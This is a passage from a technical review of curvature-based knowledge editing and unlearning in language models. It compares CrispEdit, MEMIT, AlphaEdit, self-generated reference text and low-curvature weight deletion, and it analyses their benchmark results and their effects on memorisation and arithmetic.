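Raising γ protects capabilities more strongly but can make edits less reliable. On ZsRE, GSM8K stayed at 73% or higher for every γ from 0.5 to 0.99, but reliability with QA context fell from 80.5% at γ = 0.7 to 37.8% at 0.99. On CounterFact, γ = 0.5 reduced GSM8K to 43.5% and reliability to 45.5%, while γ = 0.6 was enough to keep GSM8K at 75.0%. The safe threshold evidently depends on the edits, so it can't be determined in advance from the capability data alone. For both datasets, the main results use the threshold that gave the highest reliability in this comparison.

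The amount of reference text mattered surprisingly little. These runs used ZsRE and γ = 0.9.

| Reference samples | Reliability, QA context | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no projection) | 46.8 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 48.8 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 74.0 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| 10,000 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 68.4 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 68.3 |

The steady improvement up to 50 samples is good evidence that the projection itself protects the model. The projection also makes the edits more reliable, probably because a model that can still write fluently is better at stating its new facts. But a hundred passages from Wikipedia can't represent everything a language model does. If they are enough for these benchmarks, the benchmarks probably depend mainly on directions that almost any text uses.

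After 10,000 ZsRE edits, CrispEdit's reliability was 77.4% with QA context, compared with 53.5% for LocBF-FT and 0.3% for AlphaEdit. The model edited with CrispEdit scored 71.0% on GSM8K, so the method still protected existing abilities well. But without the QA context, its reliability was only 31.1%, little more than half its level after 3,000 edits.

Ikram and colleagues didn't compare flat directions with an equal number of random ones, which would show whether curvature matters or whether any restriction would work. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *CurvDelta* for a related method that also uses K-FAC. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget facts about invented authors, using low-curvature, random or high-curvature subspaces of the same dimension. Only the low-curvature version forgot strongly while keeping its other knowledge. At the highest learning rate,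 the other two lost general performance and still forgot less. The updates may have differed in length, but this is a better-controlled test of flatness than any in the AlphaEdit literature.

### Unlearning

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Ikram and colleagues also claim less than 1% average damage for safety unlearning (removing unsafe knowledge or behaviour), but the abstract includes no scores for those tasks. Xiao and colleagues tested CrispEdit on two other kinds of unlearning, with less favourable results.

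In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to forget 5% or 10% of the invented authors. Its score on the knowledge it was meant to retain started at 62.7. With the SimNPO training objective, CrispEdit lowered this score to 59.3 in the 5% task and 42.0 in the 10% task, compared with 54.6 and 38.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. With the NPO objective, CrispEdit's scores were 63.3 and 60.7. In the second test, Llama-2-7B was trained to forget passages from books. With SimNPO, CrispEdit lowered its retained-knowledge score from 69.1 to 53.8, compared with 46.8 for ordinary fine-tuning.

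The projection usually helped, but the damage could far exceed 1%. These results come from a competitor, the method was designed for other tasks, and neither test involves dangerous knowledge. They are a reason to want the figures behind the abstract's claim, but they don't refute it.

### Whether the constraint holds

The original problem limits the divergence to ε, but CrispEdit's algorithm doesn't use ε. The mask limits which directions the edit can use, while the learning rate, the 25 training steps and an early-stopping rule determine how far the edit moves the weights. Ikram and colleagues suggest trust-region methods, which do limit that distance, as future work.

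Xiao and colleagues point out that CrispEdit's edit doesn't stay in the permitted directions either. CrispEdit projects each gradient onto those directions and then passes it to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Suppose the only permitted direction is (1, 0.1). The projected gradient is then a multiple of that direction, but Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), which has a component of 1.09 in the permitted direction and 0.90 in the barred one.

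CurvDelta projects the weight change instead of the gradient, which keeps the whole update inside the subspace. With identical projectors, this improved forgetting at both learning rates tested but raised the score for retained knowledge by only 0.2 and 0.5 points. Adam does leak part of the update outside the subspace, then, but the leakage did little harm in that test.

A larger problem is that the curvature estimate can be far too low even when the update stays inside the low-curvature subspace. For the low-rank version of their method, Xiao and colleagues compared K-FAC's prediction with the divergence they measured on the data to be retained. In one run, the prediction was 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ and the measured value was 0.041, about 11 million times as large. They note that the two values differ in scale but rise and fall together across settings.

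A wrong constant in the K-FAC factors can't fully explain the gap between predicted and real divergence, because the ratio between them varied from about 0.8 million to 25 million. With γ = 0.5, raising the learning rate fivefold multiplied the predicted divergence by 16 and the real divergence by only 1.9. So the quadratic formula doesn't describe these updates, although choosing directions with it works better than choosing them at random. In the same setting, CrispEdit's measured divergence was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for ordinary fine-tuning, even though CrispEdit kept more of the general performance.

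### Rare behaviour

The five benchmarks cover general knowledge, instruction following, common misconceptions, school science and arithmetic. They don't cover programming, languages other than English, long documents or refusals of harmful requests. A 200-question test would usually miss a failure that affects one prompt in a thousand.

The mask isn't guaranteed to protect such cases, because γ is a share of the total curvature. If a behaviour makes up a thousandth of the reference data and its own curvature, summed over all directions, is 50 times the average, it contributes 5% of the total. With γ = 0.9, the permitted directions can hold up to 10% of the total, so they could include every direction to which this behaviour is sensitive. Enforcing ε wouldn't solve the problem, because ε limits an average and a rare behaviour can exceed it many times.

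Raising γ to 0.99 would keep edits out of directions that hold at least four fifths of that behaviour's curvature, but only 37.8% of edits on ZsRE succeed at that setting. A behaviour that never occurs in the Wikipedia sample adds nothing to the total curvature, so even a very high γ protects it only where it shares sharp directions with ordinary text.

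## Directions that are flat only on the reference data

A direction can look unused in the reference text but still matter for other text. In the two-coordinate example, keys from Wikipedia have the covariance diag(100, 0.01) and the new fact has the key k\* = (1, 0.1). Suppose that keys from worked arithmetic have the covariance diag(1, 25), so arithmetic relies on the second coordinate, which Wikipedia hardly uses. The table shows how much ROME's update disturbs each kind of text, in units of ‖R‖², as the share of arithmetic in the reference text grows.

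| Arithmetic in the reference text | Average squared disturbance, Wikipedia | Average squared disturbance, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 2,451 |
| 1% | 4.95 | 1,569 |
| 10% | 54 | 175 |

Replacing a tenth of the reference text with arithmetic cuts the damage to arithmetic by a factor of 14 but makes the damage to Wikipedia text 55 times as large. The edit has to change some coordinates to store the new fact, and here each coordinate affects the loss on one of the two kinds of text.

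An edit can disturb arithmetic even when the edited fact has nothing to do with it. Liu and colleagues argue that editors using C⁻¹ should leave unrelated concepts alone, but they assume that the old keys come from the distribution that C describes. They multiply each key by C^(−1/2), which gives the reference keys the same spread in every direction. An edit then has no effect on an old key if the rescaled old and new keys are at right angles, as they expect for independent concepts. In the example, a rescaled Wikipedia key has an average squared length of 2, while a rescaled arithmetic key has one of about 2,500. Because the arithmetic keys are so long, even a small departure from a right angle causes a large disturbance.

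### Changing the text behind MEMIT

Kwon and colleagues tested how the choice of reference text affects edits to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, whose training data are public. They used MEMIT to install 2,000 CounterFact facts at once and repeated the edit with C measured on different texts. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, scored by running the model's code.

| Reference text | Efficacy | Locality | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
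|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (unedited model) | – | – | 59.2 | 77.3 | 39.0 |
| Wikipedia, the usual copy | 83 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 14.0 |
| Wikipedia, from the Dolma collection | 79 | 46.2 | 55.0 | 37.8 | 23.2 |
| OLMo-2's pretraining mix | 79 | 45.5 | 55.2 | 48.5 | 23.8 |
| Text written by OLMo-2 itself | 77 | 42.9 | 54.8 | 48.3 | 26.8 |

With the usual Wikipedia text as the reference data, the model kept most of its general knowledge but lost more than half of its arithmetic ability and almost two thirds of its programming ability. Using the pretraining mix instead raised the GSM8K score by 13 points, as expected if Wikipedia text leaves the directions for arithmetic unprotected.

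The HumanEval scores don't fit this explanation nearly as well. Switching to a different copy of Wikipedia raised the number of problems solved from 23 to 38, almost matching the 39 solved with the pretraining mix. Both copies contain little code, so something other than subject matter must have raised the score, perhaps the way the researchers sampled the text, or chance. Kwon and colleagues take the Dolma result as confirmation that Wikipedia's subject matter is responsible, but only the GSM8K scores support that.

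The pretraining mix is 95.4% web pages, 2.1% code and only 0.6% mathematics, so web pages may provide much of the protection for arithmetic. The researchers measured a separate C for each component and took the weighted average, so they could test this with little extra computation by leaving the mathematics out of the average.

Efficacy also fell when other text replaced Wikipedia, and a less effective edit usually does less damage. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are more convincing evidence that the reference text itself can make a large difference, because efficacy did not fall. In the opening case, with Wikipedia as the reference text, efficacy was 91.6% and GSM8K fell from 77.8% to 4.0%. With text generated by Llama, efficacy was 93.0% and GSM8K fell only to 37.5%. Locality and MMLU were also better.

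It doesn't prevent the collapse, though. Llama still lost half of its arithmetic ability after 2,000 edits, and its GSM8K score was 0.1% after 5,000.

### Reference text written by the model

Most developers keep their pretraining data secret. Post-training, the later training on instructions and preferences, also changes how a model uses its layers. Kwon and colleagues therefore propose Moir, a method in which the model generates its own reference text.

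The procedure starts with one token drawn at random from the vocabulary. The model then generates up to 256 more tokens, sampling each from its own probabilities. Repeating this 100,000 times without filtering gives 17 to 25 million tokens, depending on the model, and takes about two hours per model. The researchers then run the text through the model, collect the keys at the layers to be edited, and average kkᵀ as usual.

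Each sample starts with a random token because a chat model given no text tends to write as if it were answering a question. When OLMo-2 received only the start-of-text marker, more than half of its samples began with the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and many continued with phrases like "Certainly!". With one random token in front, no first token accounted for more than 0.66% of the samples. Thirty printed examples include SQL, C++, French, a proof and a sports report.

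Several random tokens in a row usually make nonsense. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a model recovers from one odd token within a step or two, whereas a longer nonsense prefix keeps influencing what follows. They compared prefixes on OLMo-2 using a combined score for six benchmarks, averaged over runs of 1,000 to 5,000 edits. One random token scored 0.607, four scored 0.565 and the start marker alone scored 0.544. About four fifths of the gap between one token and four comes from the run with 5,000 edits, where all the scores were very low. At 1,000 edits, four tokens did slightly better than one. The results are fairly good evidence for using random tokens, but only weak evidence that one is the best number.

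The post-training explanation also needs better evidence. Kwon and colleagues compared texts by the probability the model assigns to each document, and by this measure self-generated text is much closer to the post-training data than Wikipedia is. But two documents can be equally probable and have quite different keys. The paper also proves an upper bound on the difference between two key covariances, based on a distance between the two distributions of text. The distance between the distributions of probability scores is never larger than that distance and may be smaller, so the measured value doesn't bound the difference between the covariances. OLMo-2's post-training data are public, and measuring C on them would test the explanation directly.

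Self-generated text does not clearly beat the pretraining mix either, although the abstract presents the mix as inadequate. Each data source did better on GSM8K in two of the four OLMo-2 runs.

### AlphaEdit and Qwen3

Qwen3-8B scored 88.2% on GSM8K before editing. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in one batch, it scored 10.9% with Wikipedia as the reference text and 79.9% with its own text.

But AlphaEdit installs a smaller share of the facts as the batch grows. At 20,000 edits, efficacy was only 38.8% even with Wikipedia as the reference data. With self-generated text, efficacy fell from 72.8% at 5,000 edits to 47.4% at 10,000, while GSM8K accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.9%. The model's arithmetic probably survived partly because it learned so few of the facts.

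Sequential editing gives a fairer comparison. After 5,000 edits made one at a time with Wikipedia as the reference data, Qwen3 had 81.4% efficacy and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. With its own text as the reference data, it had 85.3% efficacy and scored 56.5%.

However, replacing Wikipedia with self-generated text lowered locality, from 57.3% to 36.9% in the same runs, from 60.5% to 45.1% on OLMo-2, and from 53.6% to 43.3% on Llama-3.1. This is the trade-off in the two-coordinate example, since Wikipedia is good reference text for protecting encyclopedic facts, and locality measures how well those facts are protected. Kwon and colleagues call the change a strict improvement on average, but their editing score combines locality with measures that improved.

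AlphaEdit uses C only to build its projector P, so these differences must come from P. That seems to conflict with the FisherEdit experiments, in which disabling the projector barely changed the editing scores. Different thresholds may explain this. The FisherEdit experiments used AlphaEdit's default, which removes only a few dozen directions, whereas Kwon and colleagues chose a threshold for each model from values between 0.0005 and 0.02. A lower threshold removes more directions, so the choice of text matters more.

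On the other two models, the choice of reference text hardly affected arithmetic under AlphaEdit. After 5,000 sequential edits, Llama-3.1 scored 66.4% on GSM8K with Wikipedia and 68.9% with its own text. Reference text without worked arithmetic is evidently not enough to cause a collapse.

### Why closed-form editors ignore the output side

K-FAC describes a layer's curvature with an input factor A and an output factor S, but fact-editing methods use only A. Kwon and colleagues prove that adding S would not change the edit if the method fits the new facts exactly.

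Suppose the cost of a weight change is its full K-FAC curvature, tr(S ΔW A ΔWᵀ), and the edit must satisfy ΔWK = R. The proposed solution is

ΔW\* = R(KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀA⁻¹.

Any other edit that installs the same facts can be written as ΔW\* + D, where DK = 0. It costs

tr(S ΔW\* A ΔW\*ᵀ) + 2 tr(S ΔW\* A Dᵀ) + tr(S D A Dᵀ).

Since ΔW\*A = R(KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹Kᵀ, the middle term contains KᵀDᵀ, which is the transpose of DK and therefore zero. The last term can't be negative. So ΔW\* minimizes the objective whatever S is, because the constraint already fixes the layer's output for every new key.

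MEMIT doesn't fit its facts exactly, so the proof covers it only in the limit where λ approaches zero. If S were part of MEMIT's penalty, an edit to a single fact would make a fraction a/(λs + a) of the wanted change along an output direction with eigenvalue s, where a = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. With λ = a = 1, the edit would make half of the change along a direction with s = 1 but only a tenth along one with s = 9. At its usual settings, MEMIT doesn't account for the output side because its developers left S out of the objective, and including S could make the edits less disruptive.

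An editor that uses gradient descent on the answer itself has even more freedom, because many different layer outputs can make the model produce "Rome". S can help choose one that disturbs other predictions less.

### CrispEdit also used Wikipedia

CrispEdit's results seem to contradict the idea that measuring curvature on Wikipedia leaves arithmetic unprotected. Ikram and colleagues also used Wikipedia to measure curvature, and their editor preserved performance on GSM8K. The two groups each made 3,000 CounterFact edits to closely related models.

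| | MEMIT | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Layers edited | 3–8 | 19–23 |
| Curvature | inputs only | inputs and output gradients |
| How the editor finds the change | formula | gradient descent |
| GSM8K before editing | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| GSM8K after editing | 0.0% | 76.5% |

Neither the number of edits nor the model can explain much of this difference. When Ikram and colleagues ran MEMIT on their own model with the same facts, its GSM8K score also fell to zero. The remaining possible causes are the output gradients, gradient descent and the choice of layers.

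The best evidence that the output gradients matter comes from Adam-NSCL, which also uses gradient descent but ignores those gradients, though its training settings may differ too. It protected arithmetic no better than ordinary fine-tuning without projection. Adam-NSCL scored 16.5% on GSM8K after the CounterFact edits and 39.0% after the WikiBigEdit edits, while fine-tuning scored 18.0% and 59.0%. CrispEdit scored at least 74% after both sets of edits.

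Output gradients could plausibly make up for narrow reference text. Arithmetic may need keys that Wikipedia lacks, but its answers pass through the same later layers, so if predictions on Wikipedia text are very sensitive to an output direction, arithmetic probably is too. Including S in the curvature lets CrispEdit block changes along that direction even for rare keys.

Editing can also preserve arithmetic without any reference text. LocBF-FT, which fine-tunes a single layer, kept GSM8K between 73.5% and 75.5% on all three datasets. UltraEdit, which relies on statistics gathered during editing, kept it between 73.0% and 74.5%. UltraEdit installed few of the facts from ZsRE and CounterFact, but its reliability on WikiBigEdit was 59.2% with question-answering context. So a good GSM8K score doesn't by itself show that Wikipedia was adequate reference text. CrispEdit did much more damage without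 its projection, which is stronger evidence that curvature from Wikipedia protected arithmetic in that setting.

The choice of which layers to edit could matter as well. In Llama, a change at layer 8 passes through 23 more layers before it reaches the output, while a change at layer 23 passes through only eight. Neither group compared early and late layers with the same editor.

Even AlphaEdit, which both groups tested with Wikipedia text, gave very different results. Ikram and colleagues found a GSM8K score of 37.5% after 3,000 CounterFact edits, while Kwon and colleagues found 66.4% after 5,000. Ikram's group used the settings supplied with a public editing toolkit, and Kwon's group tuned the threshold. These settings may account for the difference of almost 30 points, which makes any comparison between the two papers unreliable.

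Four runs of one editor would distinguish between most of these explanations. All four would use gradient descent on the same model, layers and 3,000 facts, with the same number of permitted directions, and stop at the same level of edit success. Two would measure curvature on Wikipedia and two on self-generated text. In each pair, one run would use only A and the other would use both A and S.

If output gradients explain CrispEdit's success, using Wikipedia as the reference data should protect arithmetic when the editor uses A and S, but not when it uses A alone. If gradient descent explains it, Wikipedia should protect arithmetic in both cases. Running MEMIT on layers 19 to 23 would then show how much the choice of layers contributes. The tests should cover programming as well as arithmetic.

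### English reference text and other languages

If arithmetic is vulnerable to edits because the reference text lacks it, languages missing from that text should be vulnerable too. English Wikipedia contains very little Hindi or Urdu, so an editing method that uses it as reference text might damage a model's Hindi and Urdu more than its English.

Verma and colleagues provide only indirect evidence, because they tested whether facts edited in English carry over to other languages and left the effects on grammar and other linguistic abilities to future work. They translated about 400,000 tokens of English Wikipedia into German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, which kept the subject matter constant, and measured C for each language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions that the distant languages used least were more than 75° away from those that English used least, while German was closer to English.

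This suggests that directions that look flat on English text may not be flat on Hindi. But small subspaces of a 14,336-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles anyway, and 400,000 tokens give only rough estimates of the smallest eigenvalues. Comparing two halves of the English text would show how much of the angle is due to noise.

If anything, the effects of actual edits suggest the opposite. When Verma and colleagues edited layer 20 with ROME in English, 21% of the change reached the same fact's key in German, compared with 8.6% in Chinese, 2.5% in Hindi and 1.5% in Urdu. This is bad for anyone who wants a correction to work in every language, but it also means the edit barely disturbed the Hindi and Urdu keys.

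The ratio of MEMIT's unwanted effects on other facts to its wanted effect was higher for Hindi and Urdu than for German. This doesn't show that the unwanted effects were larger in Hindi and Urdu, because the wanted effect was much smaller. Under ROME, the wanted effect was about an eighth as large for Hindi as for German. If the same is true of MEMIT, equally large unwanted effects would give a ratio of 32 to 40 for Hindi, compared with 4 to 5 for German. The measured ratios were only 8 to 20.

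English Wikipedia contains little German or Hindi, so scarcity in the reference text can't explain the gap between the two. German's greater similarity to English is a more likely cause. We therefore still don't know whether editing does more damage to languages missing from the reference text. One could test this by making the same English edits twice, once with C measured on English and once with C measured on all five languages, and then testing the edited models in Hindi and Urdu. Verma and colleagues already have the five matrices and a suitable test, XNLI, a multilingual benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used it only to check a separate training method meant to align the languages.

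## What low-curvature weights store

Deleting the part of a weight matrix that lies along flat directions can do a model considerable harm. When Merullo and colleagues did this in three layers of OLMo-2-7B, the model stopped reciting most of the training text it had memorised, but it also lost about a third of its ability to solve arithmetic problems and much of its factual knowledge.

### How the deletion works

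The method starts from a layer's two K-FAC factors, A for the inputs and S for the output gradients. Let vⱼ be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and let uᵢ be the eigenvectors of S, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Any weight matrix W for that layer is then a sum of components,

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Each component takes the part of the input along vⱼ and adds to the output along uᵢ. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ. Merullo and colleagues rank the components by curvature, keep the sharpest ones that together make up 60% of the total curvature, and set every other Cᵢⱼ to zero. Each deleted component is flat, but together they make up the other 40%. CrispEdit ranks directions the same way, but it keeps the existing weights and adds its changes in the low-curvature directions.

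The deletion applies only to the up and gate projections, the two matrices that compute a feed-forward block's keys, in layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32. Merullo and colleagues found these settings by trying many layers and thresholds on about 500 passages that the model had memorised. They needed a list of memorised text to choose the settings, although measuring the curvature does not require one.

### Why memorised text looks flat on average

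Suppose the reference data contain 10,000 passages, and the model has memorised 50 of them. One shared weight has a curvature of 1 on every passage. Each memorised passage also depends on a private weight, which has a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero on all the others.

On a memorised passage, the private weight has a hundred times the curvature of the shared one. Averaged over all 10,000 passages, the shared weight has a curvature of 1 and each private weight has 100/10,000 = 0.01, so the shared weight now has the higher curvature. The total is 1 + 50 × 0.01 = 1.5, and the shared weight accounts for two thirds of it. A 60% threshold therefore keeps the shared weight and deletes all 50 private ones. If each private weight has the value 0.4, deleting it raises the loss on its own passage by ½ × 100 × 0.4² = 8. Deleting all 50 raises the average loss by only 8 × 50/10,000 = 0.04.

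Averaging dilutes the curvature in such private directions but can't cancel it, because the Fisher matrix of a single passage has no negative eigenvalues. This contradicts Merullo and colleagues, who write that these directions largely cancel in the average. In this example, the 50 diluted contributions still add up to a third of the total.

Much of the evidence that individual memorised examples are sharp comes from studies that changed the inputs instead of the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), for instance, compared image generators trained on 10,240 pictures. Those trained on celebrity faces memorised 23% to 40% of their pictures, while those trained on ImageNet memorised almost none and had lower input curvature. Merullo and colleagues consider the difference between inputs and weights unimportant here.

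Their measurements on OLMo-2 fit the dilution account. At layer 22, memorised text activated the flatter half of the eigenvectors 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly. These differences are modest, so both kinds of text evidently use both parts of the matrix.

A weight can have low average curvature because it matters a lot to a few passages or because it matters slightly to all of them. An average of 0.01 could come from a curvature of 100 on one passage in 10,000 and zero on the rest, or from a curvature of 0.01 on every passage. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the company where Merullo and colleagues work, considers only the first case when it infers that a flat direction matters to very few examples. Deleting many weights of the second kind would make the model slightly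 worse at everything.

### What the model lost

To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues gave the model 64 tokens from a memorised training passage and checked whether it continued with the exact next 48. The unedited model almost always did. After the deletion, it succeeded on 3.4% of passages that were not used to choose the settings. It succeeded on 16.1% of famous historical quotations, where it had to supply the last eight tokens.

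The deletion also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity on a held-out sample rose from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase of 0.18 in the loss per token. The unedited OLMo-2-1B, which has a seventh as many weights, has a perplexity of 23.19 on the same kind of text, so the deletion removed nearly all of the larger model's advantage.

On the benchmarks that Merullo and colleagues highlight, the edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with the source text. It kept 74% to 86% on questions answered from memory and 66% to 74% on mathematics. The table compares some of these results with those of BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that takes a list of passages to forget and trains a mask to switch off individual weights.

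| Test | Unedited | Low-curvature part deleted | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage | 86.3 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| TriviaQA, source supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
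| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Exact recitation, training text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Exact recitation, quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |

BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more but did much less harm to arithmetic and factual recall, so an edit that raises perplexity this much does not necessarily cause the losses in the middle column. Deleting randomly chosen components of the same total size would have been a closer control.

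The edit seems to have harmed calculation more than reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, finding 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse and setting up the correct sum. But it then wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 220, where the original model had written 260. Most of the edited model's answers follow the original less closely. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score was 26.1% before the edit and 26.3% after.

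Reasoning and arithmetic are less clearly separated than the highlighted ranges suggest. The multistep arithmetic score fell to 40% of its original value, well below the range given for mathematics. The score for judging whether a set of directions leads back to the start, which takes both logic and counting, fell from 70.8% to 62.4%. The gain on Boolean expressions is 12 more correct answers out of 250, which could be chance.

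Across 26 kinds of factual relation, accuracy fell most on the least common ones, such as a company's chief executive, where it lost as much as 78% of its original value. It hardly changed on common ones, such as a country's largest city. Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by a rough proxy for frequency, taken from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so the trend is more reliable than the position of any single relation. Dilution predicts this trend, because weights used on fewer examples have lower average curvature.

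The loss of arithmetic ability is harder to explain. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the edited model lost memorised sums or a precise mechanism that ordinary text rarely requires. In either case, editing low-curvature weights risks damaging a model's arithmetic.

It is less certain that curvature is the best way to find these weights. Merullo and colleagues also tried a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by size and needs no data. On the 7B model, cutting the small components in layer 21 did about as well as the curvature method, reducing recitation to 3.0% on training text and 17.5% on quotations, with a perplexity of 22.49. On the 1B model, the curvature method reduced recitation of quotations further (27.7% against 39.6%). The benchmark tables don't include the singular-value edit, so they can't show whether it also damages arithmetic.

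### Memorisation in other networks

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test, because researchers can force them to memorise. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels wrong. Deleting low-curvature components from its first and last feed-forward blocks cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model then gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

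Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment on smaller networks, where they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly instead of using K-FAC. They added 500 randomly labeled noise images to the CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a classifier until it classified every image correctly. When they kept only about 45 of the sharpest directions in the first layer, accuracy was close to its maximum on the photographs but below 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, no threshold kept accuracy high on the photographs and low on the noise images.

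In a second classifier, trained with 10% wrong labels, the result depended on which images were used to compute the Fisher matrix. When the matrix was computed from correctly labelled images only, the sharp directions across the whole network favoured the true task. Most of that separation disappeared when the wrongly labelled images were included too. In the first layer, correctly and wrongly labelled images contributed in the same proportion at every level of curvature, so memorised examples aren't always concentrated in the flat directions.

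Memorised examples sometimes share weights. In tests on single noise images, Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine directions to which the network's output for that image was most sensitive. Accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. When they did the same for a wrongly labelled photograph, accuracy on the other wrongly labelled photographs was still 99.8%.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tracks memorised passages through the training of the Pythia language models. For each passage, the paper reports the cosine between the gradient of the passage's loss and the weight updates from other text. For passages that occur at most five times in the training data, this cosine stayed near zero on average, so other text neither strengthened nor erased them. For more frequent passages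 it became negative, so training on other text kept weakening the memory and repetition had to restore it.

The private-weight picture therefore fits rare passages better than common ones. But passages that the model had not memorised also had cosines near zero, so being undisturbed can't by itself explain why some rare passages are memorised. Eichin and colleagues also found that lower layers were the most involved, whereas Merullo and colleagues cut layers 23 to 25. Both could be right, because a late layer can be a good place to interrupt recitation even if it doesn't store most of the memory.

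### Deleting weights and adding new ones

Editing a fact means adding something to the weights, so the harm done by a deletion is only indirect evidence about edits.

One difference is the size of the step. In the example with 50 memorised passages, deleting a private weight of 0.4 raises the loss on its passage by 8. Changing that weight by 0.02 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.02² = 0.02, which is 400 times less. Goodfire describes the deletion as heavy-handed. Bernstein and colleagues point out that removing eigenvectors can move the weights a long way, although the Fisher matrix describes only small steps.

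CrispEdit's CounterFact edits suggest that additions to the low-curvature part can leave arithmetic intact, as they did at the same 60% threshold. But at 50%, the GSM8K score fell about as low as OLMo-2's did after the deletion, so an addition can do as much damage as a deletion. The two experiments used different models, reference text and layers, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

Adding to a weight can also cause harm where deleting it would not. If a private weight is already zero, deleting it changes nothing, but setting it to 0.4 changes the output for every input that reaches it. The good reasoning scores after the deletion show that those tests didn't depend on the removed weights, but new weights in the same directions could still affect reasoning.

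The deletion altered the matrices that compute the keys, while ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change a different matrix. Repeating the deletion on that matrix would give more direct evidence about what those editors might overwrite.

### Learning outside the sharpest directions

How did training put useful content into flat directions, if the gradient there is small? In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found that, after a short period of training, the gradient lay almost entirely along the few sharpest eigenvectors of the Hessian, about as many as there were classes in the data. They inferred that learning might happen mostly in those directions, which would mean that little of it happens in the flat ones.

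Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the inference directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*. They trained three small networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Once about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the sharp subspace, they continued training with either the full update, only the part of it in the sharp subspace, or only the rest. They recomputed the sharp subspace at every step.

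The training loss stopped falling when only the sharp part of each update was applied, even though that part was nearly the whole update. Applying only the rest reduced the loss about as fast as ordinary training. Both networks still had plenty to learn when training switched to these partial updates, since the image network's accuracy was 53% and the transformer's was 69%.

Song and colleagues explain the result with a two-weight loss,

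L = ½(1000x² + y²).

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length points along the sharp direction x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. The network is in a steep-sided valley whose floor slopes gently downwards. Random batches keep pushing x up the sides, and most of each update brings it back down. The small steps in y make lasting progress. When Song and colleagues switched to noise-free gradients computed on all the data, the alignment with the sharp subspace disappeared almost at once.

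The sharp part may have another function: *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that movement there reduces the curvature itself.

These results may not carry over to language models, because the transformer in these experiments had only two layers and learned to sort 1,000 sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) provides some evidence from a larger model. It found that gradients also approximate the sharpest directions within the weight matrices of a LLaMA-style model with 120 million weights.

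Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, went further by changing the updates during training. For a LLaMA model with 72 million weights, they halved the part of each update in the sharp subspace and multiplied the rest by four. After 50,000 steps the validation loss was 2.49, compared with 2.54 after 100,000 steps of AdamW, a standard optimiser. A model with 134 million weights also trained about twice as fast, as one would expect if progress comes from outside the sharp subspace. But they estimated that subspace from the directions in which recent updates varied most, and checked the estimate against the Hessian only on a small classifier.

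Song and colleagues also define "flat" much more broadly than in the OLMo-2 deletion, counting every direction except the sharpest two or ten. The language model that Meterez and colleagues measured had thousands of large eigenvalues, followed by a long, smooth tail. By Song and colleagues' definition, nearly all of the model's directions would be flat, including many that Merullo and colleagues would keep. Training could therefore store both general reasoning and memorised passages outside the few sharpest directions, and we can't tell from the SGD experiments how much of either ends up in the tail.

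## Fine-tuning paths that bend into sensitive directions

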